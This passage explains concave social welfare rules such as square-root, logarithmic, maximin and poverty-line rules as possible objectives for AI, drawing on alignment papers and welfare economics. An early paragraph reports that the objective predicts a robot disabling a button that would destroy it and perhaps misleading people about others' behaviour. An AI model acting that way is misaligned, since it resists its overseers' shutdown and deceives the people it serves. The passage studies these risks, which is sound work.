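The ranking of outcomes also depends on whether the AI counts options or bits. A bit is one two-way choice, so one option is zero bits, two are one bit, four are two bits and sixteen are four bits. Suppose the AI can either give one person 1 option and another 16, or give both 4. The square roots of the options add up to 5 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. In bits, the same outcomes are (0, 4) and (2, 2), and the square roots add up to 2 and 2.83, so the equal outcome ranks higher. Heitzig and Potham require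 the AI to favour equality in bits, which is a much stronger demand than favouring equality in options.

So far they have tested the approach only on a very small scale. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a grid with one simulated human, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a promising sign that an AI can be useful without knowing someone's goals, but with only one human, the experiment couldn't test whether the formula reduces inequality between people. The 2026 paper leaves new experiments to later work and calls for independent researchers to look for faults in the approach.

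Some of the predicted behaviour is worrying. In a simple model with one button to pause the robot and another to destroy it, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the other, because destroying it would permanently take away the power that its help gives people. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped them achieve more of their goals. They are unsure whether this would be undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased people's power overall. Many people would probably think it was, and an AI that counted only benefits, with or without square roots, would have the same reason to deceive them.

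### Training a model on a concave objective

Companies currently train language models in a way that resembles neither proposal. They usually collect people's judgements of a model's responses, turn them into a numerical reward and adjust the model to raise the average reward. When people disagree, raising this average can favour whichever group is largest or easiest to satisfy.

Developers could fairly easily replace the average reward with a sum of square roots. Suppose a model earns an average reward of 0.81 from one group of users and 0.09 from another group of the same size. For small changes, the first group's reward has a weight of about 0.56 and the second group's about 1.67. Training would therefore favor a change that raised the second group's reward by 0.01 and lowered the first group's by 0.02, even though it lowered the overall average. The developers would have to update the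 weights as the rewards changed, and the second group's extra weight would shrink as its reward caught up.

They would also have to decide whether to take the square root of the reward for each response, which gives an ex post rule, or of each group's average reward, which gives an ex ante rule. The ex ante rule allows bad responses to a group as long as good responses to the same group make up for them.

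Researchers have tried other concave rules in this role. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes methods that combine the preferences of several groups through a social welfare function or a bargaining rule. One method uses Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of people's gains, and so is the logarithmic rule applied to gains. Others aim to be robust across groups, typically by focusing on the group for which the model does worst. According to the survey, these methods make models fairer and less likely to be dominated by one group, but their behaviour depends strongly on which welfare function the developers choose. Setting ε to 1/2 would therefore be a substantive choice here too.

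*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to maximize √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. This is the square root of a product, not a sum of square roots. It ranks outcomes in the same order as UL itself, so it is a version of the logarithmic rule. If U is 0 and L is 1, √(UL) is 0. If both are 0.25, √(UL) is 0.25, so the second outcome ranks higher. The square roots add up to 1 in both cases, so the square-root rule ranks them equally.

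Zhu and colleagues chose the product partly because it ensures that both sides count in training. The two sides are a user and the model, rather than two people. The user's welfare depends half on the quality of the answer and half on how long the response and the reasoning take. The model's "welfare" is really a list of things the developers want from it, with 40% of the weight on quality, 20% on length and 40% on whether it reasons in the required format and about the right payoffs.

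Before it answers, the model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user. Each entry pairs something the model could do, such as answer directly or ask a clarifying question, with how detailed the user's next question might be. The model then looks for the pair with the highest √(UL). Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. They compared it with versions trained on the user's welfare alone, the model's welfare alone and an equally weighted sum of the two.

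| Task | User's welfare, trained on the sum | User's welfare, trained on √(UL) | Model's welfare, trained on the sum | Model's welfare, trained on √(UL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| Harmful requests | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 |

The user was the worse-off party in every case and did better when training used √(UL) than when it used the sum, although the difference on harmful requests was negligible. In mathematics and writing, the model's welfare fell slightly in exchange. This is what a concave rule should do, and is evidence that such a rule can work as a training signal. On ambiguous questions and harmful requests, however, users did best when training considered only their own welfare.

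The headline result, an average improvement of 7.2% in social welfare, is less informative because Zhu and colleagues measured social welfare with the same formula they had trained the model to maximize. They also asked three people to rate responses from 1 to 5. The model trained on √(UL) averaged 4.15, and a version that had only learned to imitate good answers averaged 3.73. The comparison didn't include the model trained on the sum, so the ratings don't show whether people notice the benefit of the concave rule.

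GTAlign also shows how much control over a model's behaviour belongs to whoever sets the payoffs. After training, an operator can pause the model, edit its table of payoffs and let it continue. Adding a penalty for the cost of long answers makes it answer directly instead of asking a clarifying question. Zhu and colleagues present this as a way to adapt to different pricing plans, but acknowledge that a provider could use it to manipulate users. Any social welfare function carries the same risk, because it can't produce fair results from unfair figures for people's benefits.

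### Reporting low ratings

The people affected can also try to influence the numbers. If an AI adds up the square roots of people's ratings, people can make their gains count for more by reporting lower ratings. Suppose two people's true ratings would each rise from 0.81 to 1, but under different policies. One reports this honestly, which adds 0.1 to the total. The other subtracts 0.8 from both ratings and reports a rise from 0.01 to 0.20, which adds about 0.35, or 3.5 times as much. With a plain average, subtracting the same amount from every rating wouldn't change how much a gain counts.

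People can gain influence under either rule by exaggerating the difference between futures, but they gain more under the square root. Someone whose true ratings range from 0.81 to 1 could report 0 for the worse future and 1 for the better one. This would increase their influence about fivefold under the average and tenfold under the square root.

Hibbard points out that under both rules, people who give every future the same rating have no effect on what the AI does, however low that rating is. But under the square root, a given difference between ratings has more effect when the ratings are low. A person who rates two futures at 0.01 and 0.02 has about eight times as much influence on the choice between them as one who rates them at 0.98 and 0.99.

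Even honest ratings can cause trouble. A cheerful person and a complainer in the same situation may rate it 0.8 and 0.4. People who have grown used to hardship may rate their lives highly and so lose the priority that the rule should give them. Hibbard accepts that ratings are subjective, but he prefers them because he thinks an objective measure would need rules, which could be ambiguous, and judges, who could be corrupt.

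If everyone reported strategically, the square root would make no difference. Each person can add anything from 0 to 1 to the score of each future, and someone who wants to add 0.5 reports 0.5 under the average and 0.25 under the square root. Everyone can therefore add the same amounts as they would have under the average, and the same future wins. The square root gives priority to the worse-off only if people report honestly. If only some people do, it also rewards the rest for pretending to be worse off.

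*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* treats strategic reporting as a central problem for systems that learn from groups with conflicting preferences. A good welfare function doesn't solve this problem. The paper describes the task as partly mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people have no reason to misreport what they want.

Hibbard's design makes cheating harder because the AI learns from long observation instead of forms that people fill in, so somebody would have to act dissatisfied for months or years to mislead it. But the AI still gets its ratings by putting a question to its model of each person, and if the person would lie in reply, an accurate model produces the same false answer.

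Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem of false ratings because their AI works out what people can do instead of asking how satisfied they are. People could still hide their options, and the AI could make mistakes. In both papers, Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and lead to "wishful thinking". An AI that overestimated how many options people had would calculate that it was doing well while they lost power.

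### Wishes to hurt other people

Even honest ratings may reflect wishes that an AI shouldn't promote. Hibbard lets people rate futures out of self-interest or altruism, and his formula doesn't exclude ratings made out of spite. Suppose a resentful man rates the present at 0.04 but would rate it at 0.09 if his neighbour suffered a setback, which would lower the neighbour's rating from 0.81 to 0.65. A plain average rejects the setback, because the neighbour loses 0.16 and the man gains only 0.05. The square-root rule gives priority to people with low ratings, even when their wishes are malicious, so it approves the setback. The man's square root rises by 0.1, while the neighbour's falls by about 0.094.

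In January 2025, Cederborg argued in the LessWrong post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that hostility of this kind threatens any AI that does what a group of people wants. He uses several thought experiments, and a concave transform helps with some more than others.

The first involves an AI that always chooses the option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote, if there is one. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI would do it, however weak that preference was. A rule that adds up ratings is much safer here. If the plan would raise the majority's ratings from 0.90 to 0.91 and lower the minority's from 0.90 to 0, both the average and the square-root rule would reject it by a wide margin.

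Smaller minorities are less safe. With the same ratings, the average allows the majority to hurt a group of up to 1.1% of the population, and the square-root rule allows up to 0.55%. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 88 million victims under the average and 44 million under the square root, so the square-root rule is still hardly acceptable.

Another of Cederborg's examples is an AI that rescales people's utilities to have the same variance, then adds them up. This is meant to give everybody an equal say, but it gives enormous influence to people with extreme preferences. In the example, Bob considers one option perfect and all the others equally worthless, while an ordinary person considers many options close to the best and many close to the worst. Bob's utilities have a much smaller variance, so the rescaling stretches them much further, and he can outvote billions of people.

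By the formula for variance, the gap between Bob's favourite and the rest becomes about √N after rescaling, where N is the number of options. For someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is 2. With 10²² options, Bob outvotes 50 billion such people. If we set everyone's worst option at zero and take square roots after rescaling, he outvotes only about 220,000, but he could still outvote the whole world if there were somewhat more than 10⁴⁰ options. An AI that can redesign society or build its own successor has far more options than that. Cederborg considers successors that give each person's delegate anything from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, and varying the votes of three people produces 10⁶⁰ designs.

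Hibbard's scale solves this problem without a concave transform. Every rating must be between 0 and 1, so Bob can add at most 1 to the score of his favourite option. The scale works because it limits each person's influence, which the square root doesn't do.

Cederborg's third example is a version of Yudkowsky's CEV in which delegates bargain on behalf of everyone. If they fail to agree, a random vote decides. Bill wants everyone else to suffer, so other people's delegates have to offer him something in exchange for giving that up. The more harm he wants to do, the more they have to offer, so the cruellest people gain the most influence.

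The square-root rule would have a similar fault if we applied it to people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Suppose Ann and Bill have 10 units of benefit to share and would otherwise both have 0. The rule gives them 5 each. If Bill's plans would leave Ann at −6 without an agreement, the rule still equalizes their gains, so Ann ends up with 2, a gain of 8, and Bill with 8. If we apply the rule to levels of benefit instead, the threat makes no difference and they get 5 each. This is a strong reason for an AI to use levels rather than gains.

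Cederborg thinks these are all symptoms of a deeper problem. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else would prefer him not to be that kind of person. They all care equally strongly, nobody has any views about autonomy, and the AI could change Dave without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants will change him. Cederborg argues that an AI is safe for individuals only if each person has a meaningful say in the AI's goals for that person, and that an AI that simply follows a group cannot give them that say.

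The square-root rule fails this test because it counts everyone's ratings the same way, whether they are about the rater's own life or about Dave's. The example is somewhat artificial, since real people care about autonomy and many would give a low rating to a future in which an AI rewrote somebody's personality. But Dave would then be safe only as long as enough other people felt that way.

One remedy is to count only how well each person's own life goes and leave out their opinions about other people's lives. This is closer to what prioritarians mean by benefit, and it would protect Dave if nobody's life went worse because he cracked his knuckles. It wouldn't be enough if the resentful man enjoyed his neighbour's misfortune, since that enjoyment is part of how his own life goes. Someone would have to decide which pleasures to exclude, and Hibbard wanted to avoid relying on that sort of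 judgement.

Counting options has an advantage here, because an AI that protects people's power gives no extra weight to a wish just because someone holds it strongly. Hurting a neighbour is one possible goal among many, and the options the neighbour would lose count against enabling it. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be even less likely to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, though they haven't analysed this formally.

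## Which rules protect the worst-off better, and what do they cost?

Heitzig and Potham's curve, with an ε of 2, protects people at the bottom much better than the square root does. To compare it with other rules, suppose again that one person falls from 25 to 1 while others at 25 gain one unit each. A rule protects that person better if it requires more of these gains to justify the fall. But such a rule may also allow large total losses among everyone else for a small improvement at the bottom. The last column of the table therefore gives the largest number of people at 25 who could each lose one unit under each rule so that one person could rise from 1 to 2. All the figures are calculated from the formulas.

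| Rule | Gains needed to justify a fall from 25 to 1 | Gains needed to justify a fall from 25 to 0 | Most people who could lose one unit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 25 | 26 | 0 |
| Square-root rule | 41 | 51 | 4 |
| Logarithmic rule | 83 | no number is enough | 16 |
| ε = 2 | 625 | no number is enough | 299 |
| ε = 4 | 140,753 | no number is enough | 104,941 |
| Maximin | no number is enough | no number is enough | any number |

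### A steeper curve

The second column changes abruptly at ε = 1. When ε is below 1, someone with no benefit contributes zero to the total, so a fall to zero is a finite loss. When ε is 1 or more, the loss is infinite, and no number of gains can make up for it. With ε = 0.99, 2,550 people gaining one unit each would still justify taking someone from 25 to zero.

This absolute protection applies only at zero. Under the logarithmic rule, 200 gains justify a fall to 0.01, and 317 justify a fall to 0.0001, which is hardly better than zero. With ε = 2, justifying a fall to 0.01 takes 64,975 gains, so the protection is much stronger but still finite.

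The infinite loss at zero also causes problems. Under any rule with an ε of 1 or more, lowering a million people from 100 to 0.001 counts as an improvement if it raises one person from 0 to 0.001. If somebody is at zero whatever we do, every outcome scores minus infinity, so the rule can't rank the outcomes.

When ε is above 1, the ceiling that Heitzig and Potham use to protect a person's last choice also limits how much very large gains can count. With ε = 2, a person who starts at 25 can never add more than 1/25 to the total, while the victim's fall from 25 to 1 subtracts 24/25. With 24 beneficiaries, no gains, however large, can justify that fall. With 25, each would have to rise above 625. Under the square-root rule, 24 beneficiaries would need to gain only about 1.7 units each. Someone who objects to sacrificing one person for tiny gains may still think that enormous gains to 24 people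 should count for more.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin never allows the fall from 25 to 1 if it makes the victim the worst-off person. But if somebody else is already at 1, the lowest benefit is 1 before and after, so maximin doesn't count the fall as a loss. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are tied, and so on. In this example, the second-lowest benefit drops from 25 to 1, so leximin rules out the fall, however many people would gain.

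Leximin also uses resources that maximin would waste. Chen and Hooker describe a problem in which one person, perhaps with an incurable disease, needs far more resources than others to get the same benefit. Suppose ten people share 109 units of a resource. Nine get one unit of benefit from each unit of the resource, and the tenth gets only 0.01. Maximin gives the tenth person 100 units and the others one each, so everyone gets a benefit of 1. The logarithmic rule would give everyone 10.9 units, leaving nine people with a benefit of 10.9 and the tenth with about 0.11.

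If the tenth person could use at most 10 units, their benefit could never rise above 0.1. Maximin would then allow giving everybody a benefit of 0.1 and leaving 98.1 units unused. Leximin would require dividing those units among the other nine, raising their benefits to 11 each. Without such a limit, leximin leads to the same division as maximin, with the same large loss in total benefit.

Rawls defended maximin by asking which arrangements people would accept before they knew their own place in society. As Chen and Hooker point out, he meant it only for the design of social institutions and for "primary goods", which any rational person would want. The restriction matters because applying the principle to everyone's well-being in every decision can be very harsh. Leximin would lower a million people's well-being from 25 to 1 to raise one person's from 0.5 to 0.51. It protects whoever ends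 up at the very bottom, but allows others to be ruined for the sake of someone slightly worse off.

### Weights that depend on rank

Other rules weight people's benefits by rank instead of by how much they have. Economists call these generalized Gini rules, after the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Cousins derives both these rules and maximin from a game in which one player designs a society and an opponent then chooses the designer's place in it. If the opponent can choose any place, the designer should use maximin, which maximizes the lowest benefit. If the opponent can only choose between certain lotteries over places, the designer should weight benefits by rank.

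The standard rank-based rule gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next a weight of 3, then 5, and so on. If only the victim and the beneficiaries exist, 49 gains justify the victim's fall from 25 to 1, slightly more than under the square-root rule. But if a thousand other people are at 100 throughout, 25 gains are enough, as under the utilitarian sum. These richer bystanders take the thousand lowest weights, which leaves the victim and the beneficiaries with weights above 2,000 that differ very little in proportion. Rank-based rules lack the separability that prioritarian rules have, so here the victim's protection depends on people whom the decision doesn't affect.

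Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe a steeper version that doubles the weight at each step from the best-off person to the worst-off, giving weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The worst-off person then counts for more than everyone else together. Equal gains to the others can justify a loss to that person only if each gain is larger than the loss, so no number of one-unit gains can justify a one-unit loss. In a group of 50, though, the worst-off person counts about 560 trillion times as much as the best-off.

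A gentler version gives each person slightly less weight than the next worse-off person. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) tests one that divides the weight by 1.01 at each step up and applies it to the square roots of people's benefits. In a population of a million, this rule ranks everyone at 100 above an outcome with one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and the other 999,000 at 300. Yet on the test with one victim at 1, it allows the fall once 53 people gain a unit each. It therefore protects the victim only slightly better than the plain square-root rule, while giving up much larger gains for other people.

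### A guaranteed minimum

A more direct solution is to guarantee everyone a minimum and apply the square-root rule only above it. Chen and Hooker note that a planner can impose fairness as a constraint, for instance by ruling out every option that leaves someone below a certain level. This fails when no option brings everyone up to the minimum. Someone with an incurable disease may stay below it whatever we do, and the constraint then rules out every option.

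Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a version that still works in such cases. It sets a poverty line and measures the shortfall of each person below it as the square root of the line minus the square root of their benefit. If the line is at 4, someone at 1 has a shortfall of √4 − √1 = 1, and anyone at 4 or more has none. The outcome with the smaller total shortfall ranks higher. If two outcomes tie, the rule can compare the sums of the square roots of everyone's benefits.

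Whether this protects the victim depends on where we draw the line:

| Poverty line | One-unit gains needed to justify a fall from 25 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 or lower | 41 |
| Above 1, up to 25 | no number is enough |
| 26 or higher | 41 |

If the line is too low, the victim doesn't count as poor, so the ordinary square-root rule applies. If it is too high, the beneficiaries are poor too, and their gains add up as before. Even a well-placed line doesn't stop small gains from adding up among the poor. With the line at 16, raising 19 people from 9 to 10 justifies lowering another from 9 to 0.

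The line can also lead the rule to impose very large losses for tiny gains. With the line at 4, the rule would bring a million people down from 100 to 4 to raise one person from 3.9 to 3.91. Fleurbaey and colleagues acknowledge that many people would reject this, because they think benefits above the line should sometimes outweigh benefits below it.

The philosopher Roger Crisp defended a view of this kind in 2003. He puts the threshold at the point where an impartial, compassionate observer would stop being specially concerned about someone. People below the threshold have absolute priority over people above it, and among those below it, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are. Above the threshold, nobody has priority, so a gain to a rich person matters as much as an equal gain to a very rich one, whereas the square-root rule would still favour the less rich person. Crisp gives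 no priority to trivial benefits below the threshold, which would prevent the sacrifice for the person at 3.9 if a gain of 0.01 is trivial.

Compassion is a reasonable guide to who needs help most, but it seems to fade gradually as people's lives improve. A threshold turns this gradual change into a sudden one. If we put the threshold at 10, a substantial benefit to someone at 9 outranks any benefit to any number of people at 10, whose lives are nearly as hard. Moving the threshold changes who is on each side but doesn't remove the sudden change.

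### Switching between maximin and the sum

The Hooker–Williams rule was designed to help the worst-off without reducing everyone else's benefits too much. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) illustrates this concern with a power cut after a disaster. Sending repair crews to cities first restores power to the most homes, but may leave rural areas without power for a very long time. A manager might want to give rural customers some priority without greatly delaying repairs for everyone else.

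For two people, the rule uses maximin when their benefits are less than Δ apart and the utilitarian sum when the gap is larger. For n people, the score is

(n − 1)Δ + Σ max(b − Δ, lowest b).

Anyone within Δ of the lowest benefit counts as if they were at that lowest level, and everyone else counts at their own level minus Δ. Subtracting Δ keeps the score from jumping when someone crosses the boundary. Chen and Hooker like the rule because Δ, unlike ε, has a practical meaning. Δ is how far above the worst-off person someone can be and still deserve priority.

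When everyone starts at 25, the rule protects a single victim well. If m people gain g units each while one person falls to 1, the score changes by m(g − Δ) − 24. With Δ = 5, gains of up to five units never justify the fall, however many people get them, but gains of six units do if 25 people get them. Much like limited aggregation, the rule allows large gains to add up and outweigh one person's loss, but not small ones.

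This protection disappears if somebody else is already at 1. With Δ = 5, the victim then counts the same at 1 as at 6, so the last five units of the fall don't lower the score, while gains to people at 25 count in full. Only 20 one-unit gains are needed to outweigh the fall, fewer than under the utilitarian sum. As Chen and Hooker point out, this happens because the very worst-off person is the only one near the bottom whose actual benefits affect the score.

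Replacing maximin with leximin repairs the rule. The new method settles the lowest benefit first, then the next lowest, and so on, instead of maximizing one score. Δ controls how much priority each person gets. The method gave reasonable results on problems about healthcare and emergency shelters, and took at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ. However, the procedure is more complicated, and it is harder to see why one outcome ranks above another.

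### Two tyrannies

These rules keep running into trouble for a general reason. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), by Fleurbaey and Tungodden, examines whether tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. The square-root rule allows this, which is called the tyranny of aggregation. If we forbid it, the paper's theorem pushes us towards the tyranny of non-aggregation, in which a tiny gain to the worst-off person outweighs large losses to any number of others.

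Maximin is the clearest example of the second tyranny. Suppose we can either raise ten million people from 25 to 100 or raise one person from 1 to 1.001. Maximin requires us to help the one person, and would still require it if the larger group had ten billion people.

In the version that Fleurbaey and Tungodden developed with Vallentyne, no ranking of outcomes can meet all of these conditions:

- **No cycles.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then C is not better than A, and the same holds for longer chains.
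- **Replication invariance.** If we copy everyone in two outcomes the same number of times, the outcomes keep their ranking.
- **Priority regardless of numbers.** When the worst-off are very poor and the best-off are very rich, any gain to a worst-off person justifies a small enough loss to each of the best-off, however many there are.
- **Some aggregation.** In a large enough population, large enough gains to everyone else justify a small enough loss to one person.

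To illustrate the proof, suppose 100 people are at 0 and 400 are at 200. Suppose also that, under the priority condition, raising one poor person from 0 to 3 is worth a loss of 1 to each rich person. Doing this for each poor person in turn improves the outcome at every step and leaves 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100. Since the ranking of outcomes has no cycles, the starting point can't be better than the final outcome.

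Now take a group of five, with one person at 3 and four at 100. Suppose that, under the aggregation condition, taking the 3 units from the first person makes the outcome better if the other four each gain 100. Then (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). But copying both groups 100 times gives the two outcomes from before, where the starting point was better, which is a contradiction. Different figures for the gains and losses would only change how many steps and copies the proof needs.

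The original theorem, as Sakamoto describes it, also assumed the Pigou–Dalton principle and weak Pareto (an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it). This version needs neither. Any rule that gives each outcome a single score avoids cycles, so if it also treats copied populations consistently, it must violate one of two conditions, priority regardless of numbers or some aggregation. The square-root rule violates the first, and so does every rule with a finite ε as long as everyone has some benefit. Maximin and leximin violate the second. The poverty-line rule also violates the second, but only when the gains go to people above the line.

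A third option is to give up replication invariance. The doubling weights do this, since they rank (3, 10) above (5, 5) but, when each person is duplicated, rank (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10). Sakamoto prefers a rule that takes the average benefit of the whole population and subtracts a penalty for people below a threshold. With a threshold of 10 and weights of 0.2 on the penalty and 0.8 on the average, the victim's fall to 1 adds a penalty of 1.8 points. One-unit gains to everyone else can never make up for this, because they raise the average by less than one unit however many people there are. But in a large population, gains of slightly more than 2.25 units each would be enough.

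The difficulty is that the penalty grows with the number of victims, while the average doesn't grow with the number of beneficiaries. If we duplicated the whole population, giving two victims and twice as many beneficiaries, each beneficiary would have to gain about 4.5 units. It is hard to see why duplicating an exchange should make it worse. The rule also allows terrible sacrifices. Sakamoto imagines a society called Omelas, after Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. With the threshold at 0, the rule would lower one person from 0 to −100 to raise everyone else from 100 to 200.

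Comparing complaints one at a time, as Scanlon does, avoids both tyrannies but can produce cycles. Fleurbaey and colleagues measure a person's complaint against an outcome by how much higher the square root of their benefit would be in the other outcome, and prefer the outcome whose largest complaint is smaller. The victim has by far the largest complaint, so they always win. But for benefits to three people, this method ranks (1, 1, 15) above (1, 0, 17) and (1, 0, 17) above (0, 0, 25), yet ranks (0, 0, 25) above (1, 1, 15).

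We can remove the cycles by measuring each complaint against the most the person could get under any available option. But the choice may then depend on options that aren't chosen. Given the options (0, 0, 25), (1, 0, 16.5) and (1, 1, 15.5), for example, we would choose the second, but if the first were no longer available, we would choose the third. Two of the three authors think a theory of what we may do shouldn't have this dependence, while the other disagrees.

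The theorem doesn't imply that the two tyrannies are equally bad or equally common. As the table at the start shows, a higher ε moves a rule gradually from one towards the other. An ε of 2 is an improvement for someone who thinks that 41 small gains are too few to justify ruining a person, even though 625 such gains would still justify it. But no ε can satisfy someone who thinks that no number of small gains justifies ruining a person and who also wants large gains to millions to count against a trivial gain to one person.

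### Rights instead of a different ranking

Rights offer a different kind of protection. Nozick argued that people's rights are side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to them, whatever good would come of it. If taking the victim from 25 to 1 would violate their rights, it is wrong whether 41 people or 41 million would gain. We can still rank outcomes by the sum of square roots, but we may not violate anyone's rights to reach a better one.

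Such constraints help only when someone's rights are at stake, so a ban on harming people doesn't settle what to do about Jones in the transmitter room. Similarly, suppose a hospital can either keep one patient from falling from 25 to 1 or raise 41 patients from 25 to 26. The square-root rule recommends helping the 41, and doing so need not violate anyone's rights. Fleurbaey and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, noting that even if we consider only options that respect people's rights, we still have to decide how much priority to give the worst-off.

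Side constraints also have drawbacks. On Nozick's view, we may not violate one person's rights even to prevent five similar violations by somebody else, so more people can end up ruined. A ban on exposing people to any risk of harm without their consent would rule out driving, so we would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

We could add a right to be helped, which would cover the hospital's patient. But if this right guarantees everyone a certain level of well-being, we have to decide where to set that level and what to do when we can't bring everyone up to it, as with any other guaranteed minimum.
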